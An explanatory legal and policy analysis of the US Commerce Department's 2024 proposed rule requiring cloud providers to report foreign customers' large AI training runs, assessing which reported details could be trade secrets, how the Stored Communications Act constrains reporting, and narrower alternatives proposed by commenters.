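# Does required reporting of foreign customers' AI training endanger trade secrets?

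## The proposed rule and the report it would require

In January 2024 the United States Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to report to it whenever a foreign person uses their computers to train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. Each report would identify the customer and describe the training. Trade groups objected that this would expose confidential details of how customers build their models. But federal law restricts what officials may do with business information they hold, so a detail can reach the government without reaching a competitor. Both arguments depend on what a cloud company would have to report, and the proposed regulation would require more than Commerce described in the explanation it published alongside.

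The proposal applies to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented processing power, storage or networking. The provider owns and maintains the hardware, while the customer chooses and controls the operating system and applications. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud held about two-thirds of the world market in 2024 (Allison and Triolo, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*), and many leading AI developers train their models on this rented hardware.

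In the proposal, a training run means any use of computing power to make an AI model learn from data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The run produces model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

Under federal law (18 U.S.C. 1839(3)), business, scientific or technical information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. Companies also keep private much information that might fail this test, and the wider class that includes both is usually called confidential business information.

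### Where the reporting duty came from

In 2020 investigators discovered the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia had entered US government networks, in part through Microsoft's cloud services. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed Commerce to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order dealt with ordinary hacking. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the rule proposed by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that an attacker can rent American servers and move to replacements before investigators catch up, and that foreign resellers of American cloud capacity may not know who their own customers are. Commerce asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21 comments. According to Allison and Triolo, the effort then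 stalled amid pushback from industry.

A second duty, concerning AI, originated in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose that providers report any foreign customer who rented their computers to train a large model whose "potential capabilities" could help someone carry out cyberattacks or similar malicious activity. The report had to include at least the identity of the foreign person and the existence of the training run, and Commerce could require more. Commerce proposed both duties together on 29 January 2024.

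In *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), BIS said the rule was meant to prevent foreign malicious actors from using American cloud services to harm critical infrastructure or national security, including by training large models. Allison and Triolo saw two more motives. Export controls had barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies since October 2022, but those companies could still rent such chips through the cloud, and Washington could use the reports to see who was doing so. Officials also wanted to know who was building the most powerful models because of risks beyond hacking, including biosecurity and disinformation.

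Some commenters found the official reason weak. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), accepted the case for checking customers' identities but objected that Commerce had not explained what threat monitoring AI training would address. The harm a model does depends largely on how people use it, which nobody knows until someone deploys it. Hackers also don't need to train a model themselves. Cybercriminals had recently used Llama 2, which Meta released for anyone to download. Feldgoise and Dohmen argued that watching for deployments of dangerous models, if technically feasible, might catch misuse more precisely. They advised Commerce to go ahead with customer identification but delay the AI reporting requirement until allies had adopted similar rules, partly because foreign developers might otherwise move to non-American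 providers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, made a similar but broader complaint in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It observed that little about the exact threat was public nearly a decade after the government declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

This criticism matters for trade secrets because a report's purpose determines which details it should include. Commerce doesn't need most technical information if it only needs to know who is training large models, but it needs more if it wants to judge how dangerous a particular model is or how easily someone could steal it.

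### How the duty would work

Proposed section 7.308 would require a provider to report whenever it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the section in full in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). "Knowledge" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech, and includes having reason to know or believe something, or being aware of a high probability that it is so or will be. Commerce could infer that awareness if a provider wilfully avoided learning the facts.

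The rule covers a transaction if a foreign person makes it, or someone else makes it for that person, and if it "results or could result in" someone training a large AI model, as the rule defines it. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US person, so the rule covers a startup in Paris as well as one in Shenzhen. Proposed transactions count as well as completed ones, so a report could be due before any training begins.

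In one of the proposed rule's examples, an American company that invests in a foreign developer, and pays partly in credits for using its computers, must report if it has reason to believe the developer will spend the credits on such training. In another, a deal that the rule didn't initially cover can become reportable midway if changes in the training procedure or new findings about the model's capabilities give the provider reason to think the model will qualify.

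The proposal does not specify how large a "large" model must be. Commerce would publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules, and said they might include a training compute threshold. In the meantime, Order 14110 set an interim threshold of more than 10^26 operations on a computing cluster above a stated capacity. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought the written definition was too broad because, by their reading, any model that can write computer code has the "potential capabilities" in question, and most of the recent language models can. They urged Commerce to set a compute threshold and revise it as the technology changed.

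The provider would have to file within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. If the customer buys through a foreign reseller, the reseller would report to the provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Two companies would therefore have the customer's details before the government saw them. A provider would have to suspend service to a reseller it found persistently out of compliance.

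After the first report, BIS could ask for additional information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and the provider would have 15 days to supply everything the request covers. The text sets no other limit on what BIS could ask, so a follow-up request could be more intrusive than the standard form, which has a fixed list of headings.

Failure to report could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators could be fined up to $1 million, and individuals could also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. Commerce could exempt a provider with good anti-abuse practices from the customer identification rules, but not from section 7.308. Because the trigger is so wide and the penalties are so heavy, a provider in doubt would have good reason to file, including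 for some customers whose models turned out not to qualify.

### What the report would contain

The table compares the contents that section 7.308 would require with the description in the preamble, the explanation that precedes the regulatory text in the notice.

| Subject | Proposed section 7.308 | Preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Name and owners | Full legal name, or every name under which a business operates; beneficial owners, including the ultimate one | Name |
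| Address | Street address or principal places of business; for entities, also the place where the training request originates and the jurisdiction of organization | Address |
| Payment | Credit card and account numbers, customer and transaction identifiers, virtual currency wallets, any other source | Means and source of payment |
| Contact | Email address and telephone details | The same |
| Internet protocol (IP) addresses | Addresses used for access or administration, with the date and time of each use | IP addresses |
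| Training compute | Estimated number of operations in the run | Not mentioned |
| Timing | Anticipated start and completion dates | Not mentioned |
| Training practices | Information on practices, including the model of the main AI accelerator | Not mentioned |
| Protection of weights | Policies and procedures for storing trained weights securely and controlling access to them | Not mentioned |
| Security incidents | Cybersecurity or insider-threat events of the last four years that led to unauthorized access to weights or source code, or to other damage of major concern | Not mentioned |

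A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it. An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI work, such as a graphics processor. The published text of the accelerator item is "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", which seems to mean the model of the primary AI accelerators used in the run, though it could literally mean the AI model itself. The proposed rule does not define "training practices", and the word "including" implies that the chip is only one example of what Commerce might list on the eventual form. The items do not include the weights, the source code or the training data.

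In the preamble, Commerce says that reportable information "includes" the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, and asks the public what additional information, if any, it should require. The regulatory text a few pages later already requires five more kinds. The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, because "includes" leaves room for other items and Order 14110 allowed Commerce to add to the minimum. But a company that read only the preamble would have little reason to worry about its technical secrets, even though providers would have to follow the regulatory text if Commerce made the proposal final as written.

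The preamble therefore does not justify the technical questions one by one, and readers have to infer the reasons. An estimate of compute helps show whether a model is large enough to fall under the rule. Questions about protecting weights make sense if the fear is that hackers will steal a capable model from the company that trained it. The question about chips fits the export-control motive that Allison and Triolo described better than it fits the stated worry about cyberattacks.

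Commerce's paperwork estimate is more consistent with the short version of the report. BIS put the average time for a training report at 20 minutes, the same as for identifying and verifying a customer. That is plausible for copying out account details but looks low for a certified statement about security procedures and four years of incidents, much of which the provider would have to get from the customer.

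In the notice, Commerce also budgets $409,200 for government staff to review 500 notifications. It does not say that these are training reports, and they could equally be the annual certifications that providers would file about their identity checks. Allison and Triolo expected officials to argue that the AI provisions would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies. The $409,200 figure is unreliable, because two staff members each spending ten hours per notification, at the stated $102.30 an hour, would cost $1,023,000 for all 500. The published total corresponds to four hours each per notification.

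### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Officials hoped to issue final rules before the end of that year but had not done so when the administration changed. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Order 14110 by Executive Order 14148. Order 13984, from his first term, remains in place. His notice of 24 March 2026 continuing the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2026) lists it among the measures taken under that emergency and records a revocation only for Order 14110.

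Order 13984, which called for the customer identification rule, is still in force, but Order 14110, which directed Commerce to propose the training report, is not. Commerce might argue that it can still issue section 7.308, the training report requirement, because the proposal's formal citation of authority names Order 13984 and the emergency powers statutes but not Order 14110. That argument would be weak, because Order 13984 concerns who customers are and whether they abuse their accounts, and Commerce itself traced the training report to Order 14110.

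Commerce has announced no decision on the rule. The official record, Department of Commerce (2024), lists the document as a proposed rule under RIN 0694-AJ35, its tracking number in the federal regulatory agenda. AGORA's March 2025 copy lists it as not finalized. The announcements in BIS's *News and Updates* from July 2025 to November 2026 include neither a final rule nor a withdrawal. An agency can leave a proposal dormant for years without saying so, and this one is most likely dormant. If so, no provider has a duty to file the report in the table.

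The government has also used export controls to regulate rented computing power, with narrower reporting requirements. A January 2026 rule lets BIS consider, case by case, licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, on conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. One condition resembles the 2024 proposal. Exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote IaaS users who are located, or whose ultimate parent company is located, in China, Russia or six other named places, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Section 7.308 would cover customers from every foreign country and would require descriptions of their training runs as well as their names.

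A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that position by requiring a licence for advanced chips that the exporter knows will go into a data center providing large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Those who ship chips without a licence to certain American-owned users in five countries must file reports as a condition of their exclusion from the licence requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives has passed the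 Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to close the same cloud rental loophole, by 369 votes to 22.

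## Which reported details could be trade secrets

The trade secret objection comes from letters that business associations sent Commerce in April 2024. They said that customers treat the details of AI training as confidential, and many surely do. But five of the associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote at length about the proposal without naming any secret that a training report would reveal.

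### What the trade groups claimed

Three of the letters describe customers' training information in nearly the same words. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* argues that customers would be extremely unlikely to give providers details of their models' capabilities and training practices to pass on to the government, because those details are "confidential and proprietary". The council represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), whose members include cloud providers, called such information "extremely sensitive and confidential". The Consumer Technology Association (2024) called it "highly sensitive and proprietary".

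All three groups argued on practical grounds that providers couldn't complete the report because their customers would refuse to answer. They may well be right. But companies often refuse to share information that would never qualify as a trade secret, and none of the groups explained in their letters what a competitor could do with the answers.

The Consumer Technology Association was the only one of the five to use the words "trade secrets". It warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI as providers looked for foreign partners to avoid what they might see as "compulsory sharing of trade secrets or other AI tradecraft". The association was predicting how providers would see the rule, and didn't identify any secret belonging to their customers. It also had a more concrete worry that foreign governments could cite the American rule as a precedent when demanding similar information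 from American developers abroad. A developer that trusts the US government with its training details might not want to give them to other governments.

The other two letters are more useful because they distinguish between the items. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber of Commerce, proposed that providers report only the amount of compute and the type of infrastructure, "rather than detailed, sensitive information on training and cybersecurity practices". BSA (2024), which represents software companies, wanted to limit the report to the amount of compute. It suggested that customers file the report themselves and providers only check that they had done so. BSA also called Commerce's power to request additional information "vague and overbroad". Both groups were therefore willing to let the government have the compute figure, and the Chamber would have included the hardware too. They objected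 to the rest of the technical section and the follow-up questions.

It would be unfair to expect a trade association to publish the secrets of its members' customers in a public letter, and it may not know them. But BIS had invited commenters to mark confidential business information and file it with a public summary, so a company could have described a specific harm without giving away the details. None of the five published letters describes such a harm, even in summary. The letters are good evidence that customers would resist the questions, but little evidence about which answers would help a rival.

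### Applying the legal definition

A trade secret must be reasonably protected and must have economic value because it is secret. The second condition is harder to meet. A simple test is what a competitor could do with a reported detail that it couldn't do before.

The existence of a training run and its dates are often secret while the run is under way. A rival that learned when a new model would finish training could bring its own launch forward, though this advantage would last only until the developer announced the model. American trade secret law used to exclude such facts. The 1939 Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that courts relied on for decades, denied protection to information about single events in a business, such as the date for bringing out a new model. The current federal definition has no such exclusion, so a training schedule might now qualify. The timing of the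 report makes the exposure worse, because Commerce could receive the schedule before training begins, while it is still valuable.

The compute total would show a competitor roughly how much a developer was investing in a model, which could influence how much the competitor spent. A developer that never publishes the figure could reasonably argue that it is a trade secret. But the total doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so a competitor could rent enough hardware to match it and still end up with a worse model.

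The accelerator model is much less likely to be a trade secret. Nvidia sells the same chips to many companies, and cloud providers advertise which ones they rent out. Learning that a competitor used Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would seldom help anyone train a better model. The accelerator model might be a trade secret if a developer had worked out how to train cheaply on an unusual chip, because rivals would learn that the chip was worth trying.

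"Training practices" could cover the most valuable secrets. The phrase is undefined, but its ordinary meaning includes how a developer filters its data, in what proportions it mixes sources, and which settings it changes during the run. Developers learn these things through expensive experiments, many of which a competitor could skip if it had the results. Even a list of failed approaches would save it money. A broad answer, such as "we filter web pages for quality", would reveal almost nothing, while the filtering rules themselves could easily be a trade secret. Nobody can tell how detailed an answer Commerce's form would have required. Providers couldn't skip the question, because the text requires a response to every item.

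Descriptions of security procedures for model weights are sensitive mainly because they could help someone steal the weights, which are far more valuable than the procedures, especially if they show where the weights are or which checks are missing. A detailed and distinctive security system might itself be a trade secret, but many access policies follow published standards, and a competitor would gain little from knowing who must approve access to the weights.

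Past security incidents are the least likely of the reported details to be trade secrets. A company has strong reasons to hide a breach, because disclosure could embarrass it, lead to lawsuits and drive away customers, but a rival can't use a record of the breach to make a better product. Most incident reports would therefore be confidential business information rather than trade secrets. A report describing a weakness the company had not yet repaired would be more dangerous, mainly because a thief could exploit the weakness.

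The proposal sets so few limits on follow-up requests that it's impossible to tell in advance whether they would reach trade secrets. Answering a question about the customer's ownership would expose no technical secret, but explaining why a model was unexpectedly good at finding software flaws might require disclosing its architecture (its internal design) or the make-up of its training data. BSA's complaint is strongest for these requests, because the proposal doesn't exclude even the information that the initial report leaves out.

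Details that look harmless separately can also be valuable together, and the federal definition of a trade secret expressly includes compilations. A collection of training reports would show which foreign developers rented from which American provider and how large their projects were. Courts have often protected customer lists as trade secrets, and the collection would be an unusually informative customer list. The secret would then belong to the provider, which is perhaps what the Consumer Technology Association meant in its warning.

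### What a competitor could work out from one report

Suppose a report describes a training run that used 2×10^26 operations over 90 days on Nvidia H100 chips. That is twice the compute the Chamber suggested as a reporting threshold, over about the same period.

An H100 can perform about 989×10^12 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the run is assumed to achieve 40 percent of this maximum, or about 3.96×10^14 operations a second per chip. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.08×10^21 operations. Dividing the run's total operations by that number gives about 65,000 chips.

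The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed utilization. The run would need about 87,000 chips at 30 percent and about 52,000 at 50 percent. If the developer had used 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, about 32,500 would be enough at the original 40 percent. A competitor could still tell that the run used tens of thousands of chips.

It could also estimate the cost. Running 65,000 chips for 90 days takes about 140 million chip-hours, which would cost between $280 million and $420 million at an illustrative price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour. The report would list the customer's payment accounts but not the price it paid, so if the customer got a large discount, this estimate would be too high. The estimate would also leave out the cost of staff, data and earlier experiments.

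The model's size is harder to recover. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that the model learns and tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. A total of 2×10^26 fits a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens. It fits one with 500 billion parameters and 67 trillion tokens equally well. The equation has two unknowns, and the report supplies neither.

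A competitor might try to narrow this down with the rule of thumb that training makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute at about 20 tokens per parameter, which would suggest about 1.3 trillion parameters and 26 trillion tokens. But developers often train smaller models for longer than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, the formula gives the number of parameters used per token, and the total could be many times larger.

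A rival could use the expected completion date to estimate when the model might launch, though further training and testing after the main run could add weeks or months. A competitor that obtained these three items could form a fair idea of the developer's scale, budget and schedule, which would help it plan its own investment. It couldn't work out the mix of training data, the architecture or the source code, or reconstruct the weights, so its engineers wouldn't learn how to build the model.

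### What developers already publish

Some developers release this information themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the number of parameters, the 14.8 trillion training tokens and the 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours it used in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours in its 2025 model card for gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. A developer that publishes numbers like these can no longer claim them as trade secrets.

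Developers tend to disclose less about models whose weights they keep private. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute and data construction out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, and gave competition as one of the reasons. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro says that the company trained the model on its own accelerators but doesn't give the amount of compute. These omissions support a claim that some companies keep their compute totals secret, and they suggest that the totals have some competitive value. They don't prove that a competitor could make much use of the totals, because companies have other reasons to withhold details, including safety and the risk of lawsuits over training data.

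Even the training data disclosures required by law are general. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and synthetic data, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The summary from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also uses broad groups. LawAI notes that Anthropic has published a summary too. A competitor couldn't reconstruct a data mix from such broad headings. If "training practices" on Commerce's form meant a similar level of detail, some customers would already have published much of their answer.

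### What the courts have decided

xAI sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. The law lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and any cleaning or processing. In its request for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued, xAI argued that these disclosures would give competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It claimed, among other things, that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment.

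Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But he found xAI's claims too abstract to show that its own were, and criticized its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI had acknowledged that many developers use overlapping datasets. It did not allege that its datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

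The trade groups' letters also don't specify which training details are secret or how those details differ from common industry practice. A letter to an agency doesn't have to meet the standard of a court pleading, but a customer asking a judge to protect its training details would have to specify both.

The ruling was preliminary, and xAI has appealed. Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. xAI told the appeals court that competitors could learn which data to gather from an incomplete list of its sources. This argument is more specific than most in the 2024 letters, and it's plausible, because the name of an unusual data supplier would help a competitor even without the data. California contends that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it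 would have to publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the state, points out that developers don't have to hand over datasets, proprietary algorithms or source code.

A second xAI case also leaves open which of the company's methods would qualify as trade secrets, because it was dismissed on a ground that concerns OpenAI's conduct. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and the amended version in June. She found that xAI had not adequately alleged misappropriation, since asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

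Even if xAI won its appeal, the ruling would apply only partly to the training report. AB 2013 concerns datasets, and its twelve topics don't include compute or chips. It also requires developers to publish the information on their own websites, where every competitor can read it. PPC Land notes that Judge Bernal distinguished this kind of direct disclosure from a duty to report to the government when he considered xAI's free speech claim. A developer that has to publish a trade secret loses it at once, whereas a cloud customer objecting to section 7.308 would have to show how a detail sent to Commerce through its provider would reach a competitor.

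## How the information would pass through the cloud provider

The cloud provider would have to write the training report and send it to Commerce. Providers already hold their customers' contact and payment details and can estimate training compute from their own records. They don't know how a customer trains its model or protects the weights, so they would have to ask. The customer would therefore give its most sensitive answers to a cloud company before they reached Commerce, and some of the largest cloud companies also build AI models.

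### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the information that cloud providers collect about customers and their use of the machines, based on interviews, public information and the privacy policies of large and small companies. Providers record names, addresses, card details and the IP addresses from which customers log in. For billing, they log the type of hardware each customer rents and the hours it runs. They measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep the service running well, and some also measure how busy each chip is. They don't normally see code, training data or hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for a training run).

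The industry says providers see even less. According to SIIA's *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024), filed that January on a separate export-control rule, providers have no access to customers' workloads and hold their content in encrypted form. In its April letter, SIIA (2024) wrote that a provider normally sees only two relevant facts about a customer's model, the amount of compute and the type of infrastructure. That leaves out the power and network measurements, but in both accounts the code and training data stay hidden.

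Some of the barriers are technical. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and "confidential computing", which processes data in an isolated part of the hardware so that even the cloud operator can't read it. Others are legal. BSA notes that many contracts and some local laws stop providers from looking at customers' data except in narrow circumstances.

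A provider could therefore fill in part of Commerce's form on its own. It knows who pays, which chips it rented out and for how long, and it could use this to estimate the compute. In the earlier example of 65,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, the bill would show about 140 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 5×10^26 operations in that time, which a provider with only the bill could give as an upper limit. The run actually used 2×10^26 because the chips worked at 40 percent of their maximum, and a provider that measured how busy they were could correct for this.

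The customer would have to supply the rest, including its training practices, its procedures for protecting weights and its past security incidents. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, says providers rarely ask customers who owns them, so the customer might have to supply that too.

Cloud providers might question more customers than they reported to Commerce, and might collect technical details just to decide whether they had anything to report. SIIA pointed out that almost any purchase of computing power "could result" in someone training a large model, so a cautious provider would question nearly everyone who bought capacity. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition added that providers often lack the AI specialists to judge whether a model qualifies.

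### When the provider is also a competitor

Google rents out computers and develops the Gemini models. Heim and colleagues note that Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google are partners of Anthropic. A foreign developer renting from any of the three would describe its methods to a company with an interest in a competing model. Heim and colleagues expected cloud oversight to have little effect on competition because it would apply only to a few very large customers; however, those customers would have the most valuable training methods.

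SIIA, BSA, the Chamber of Commerce, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) did not raise this risk in their letters on the proposed rule. All five have cloud providers among their members, so they had little reason to suggest that providers might misuse the answers. SIIA came closest, saying in its January comment that customers have legitimate reasons not to share training details with "anyone, including the IaaS provider". Another commenter may have raised the risk, since Commerce received 522 submissions, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

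The Internet Infrastructure Coalition described another kind of rivalry, between resellers and the company that supplies their computing power. Resellers guard their customer lists, and the coalition warned that handing them to that supplier would cause "significant commercial harm". Its warning was about the identity checks, but resellers' training reports would go to the same supplier.

Existing contracts offer some protection. Lu reports that Amazon promises not to access or use customer content without consent, and that Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are less explicit, but allow it to process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services. These promises were written for data that customers keep or process in the cloud, so they might not cover a questionnaire that a customer returns to the provider's compliance department.

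A careful customer would want a separate agreement that let the provider use the answers only for the report and kept them away from its AI developers. Section 7.308 doesn't require one. If the provider then used a trade secret from the answers in its own models, the customer could sue for misappropriation, but without an agreement it might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Even with an agreement, the customer might never find out that a rival's engineers had learned which experiments to skip.

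### The Stored Communications Act

The main legal objection is to the next step, in which the provider reports to Commerce. Several commenters argued that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 would prohibit this report. The Act governs access to communications that service providers store, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022), and it also protects customer records.

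The Act covers, among others, companies that provide a "remote computing service", which means offering the public computer storage or processing over an electronic communications system. Commerce's definition of IaaS is very similar, so the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, concludes that most IaaS providers are covered (CDT 2024). A company that ran computers for a single partner might argue that it doesn't serve the public, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not.

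Section 2702 bars these services from giving a government entity any record or other information about a customer unless an exception applies. Foreign customers are protected too, at least when their data is in the United States. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the law protected an Indian citizen's emails on an American server.

The exceptions include customer consent, disclosures necessary to provide the service, and emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. CDT argues that renting computers to foreigners is not such an emergency, even if the President has declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, add that Congress could have made an exception for declared emergencies but did not. Litt used to be the top lawyer in the Office of the Director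 of National Intelligence, so the objection also comes from outside industry.

Without an exception, the government needs legal process. BSA explains that a subpoena is enough for basic subscriber information, such as a name, address and means of payment. Other records require a court order, and the contents of communications require a warrant. By this reading, Commerce could obtain most of the identity section with a subpoena, though CDT thinks the IP address logs might need a court order. Commerce would need a court order for the compute total, dates and training practices. BSA also suggests that some answers could count as contents. This seems unlikely, because the customer fills in the form for the provider, and the provider isn't storing it on the customer's behalf.

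SIIA also argued that logging IP addresses for the government would amount to using a pen register, a device that records whom someone contacts, without the necessary court order. This argument is less convincing because the pen register law lets providers keep such records to run and protect their services, and they already do.

The Chamber asked Commerce to explain how the report could be reconciled with the Stored Communications Act. The proposal doesn't explain this, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). But the Act would do little to protect a customer from a provider that is also a competitor. It doesn't stop a provider from asking questions, and it lets providers share customer records, other than the contents of communications, with private parties. The customer would have to rely mainly on contracts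 and trade secret law.

### Could Commerce get around the Act?

Customer consent is the most promising answer. A provider could add a contract clause allowing it to send specified details to Commerce, and refuse to rent large clusters to anyone who declined. CDT says the consent exception does not apply but doesn't explain why. An explicit clause would probably work. Lu, discussing consent to searches under the Fourth Amendment, argues that terms of service have to be clear and specific. It would be difficult to write a clause that specific for Commerce's open-ended follow-up requests.

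If a provider learned that an existing customer was training a large model, and that customer hadn't consented to disclosure, the rule would require a report that the Act prohibited. SIIA expected that providers would have to renegotiate their contracts. Some customers would presumably refuse.

If a statute authorized it, Commerce could use an administrative subpoena under section 2703 to identify a customer it already suspected, but the subpoena would produce only basic subscriber information. A court order for the technical details normally requires specific facts showing that those details matter to a criminal investigation. Training a large model is not a crime, so Commerce could rarely get such an order. CDT also mentions national security letters, which the government can use in terrorism and counterintelligence investigations. Commerce could not use any of these tools to learn routinely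 about developers it had never heard of.

Commerce could also point to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, one of the laws it cited for the proposal. Section 1702(a)(2) of title 50 seems to authorize a training report, because it lets the President require any person to report "complete information" about foreign transactions the statute covers, even before they are completed. Salgado and Litt reply that a general law from the 1970s doesn't override the later and more specific privacy rules of 1986. Courts usually read statutes this way, and the Stored Communications Act lists the permitted forms of legal process in detail.

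Commerce might reconcile the two laws by treating its demands under the emergency statute as administrative subpoenas, as the Treasury's sanctions office does with its own. But these would still let Commerce obtain only subscriber information, so a full report on any customer that hadn't consented would probably be illegal unless Congress changed the law.

CCIA cited another limit in the emergency statute, which bars even indirect regulation of "informational materials" crossing the border. It was objecting to the rule's coverage of services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. The argument is weaker when applied to renting chips to train a model.

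### Narrower reports

Commenters suggested several ways to reduce what customers would have to tell their providers. The Chamber's letter, by Voci, contains two of the four designs in the table.

| Design | What the provider would still have to ask | What the government would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Report only compute and infrastructure (Voci) | Almost nothing | Training practices, weight security, past incidents, and runs below the threshold |
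| Customer reports directly, on compute only (BSA) | Whether the customer has filed | The same technical details, and the provider's independent account |
| Provider relies on customer's certification (Internet Infrastructure Coalition) | Whether the model qualifies and, if so, everything in the full report | Reports on customers that falsely say no |
| Report only on countries of concern (Voci) | Everything, but from fewer customers | Information about developers in all other countries |

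The first design uses only facts that a provider can measure. A report would be due when a foreign customer used, for example, 10^26 operations within three months to train a model on chips in export-control category 3A090.a, which includes the H100. Voci wanted the time limit so that the rule wouldn't catch customers who reached the total slowly while doing other work. But it would also let a developer avoid the report by training more slowly. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations take about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. Half as many chips could finish the same run in 180 days without crossing the threshold in any three-month period. A developer could also avoid the report by moving a half-trained model to a second provider.

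Sources disagree about whether a provider can tell training from other heavy use. BSA, which also favoured a compute threshold, conceded that providers lack the technical ability to do so, which means the threshold would catch some customers who weren't training models. It would also miss powerful smaller models. Heim and colleagues, however, thought providers could probably recognize the largest training runs without reading any code, from data such as the number of chips and the traffic between them. Customers might disguise a run, but this would probably slow it down. They said providers couldn't check what data a customer had used without seeing the data or code, but hoped that confidential computing might eventually allow it.

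The narrow report would still tell Commerce who was training large models. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, recommended customer checks for this purpose, noting that the government cannot directly control where physical chips go after their first export, whereas cloud providers can restrict access. Lu considers reports of objective measurements, such as computing power and training time, generally permissible under the Constitution, but sees serious constitutional problems with demands for customers' underlying data. Even a compute total is a customer record under the Stored Communications Act, so the provider would still need consent or legal process to report it.

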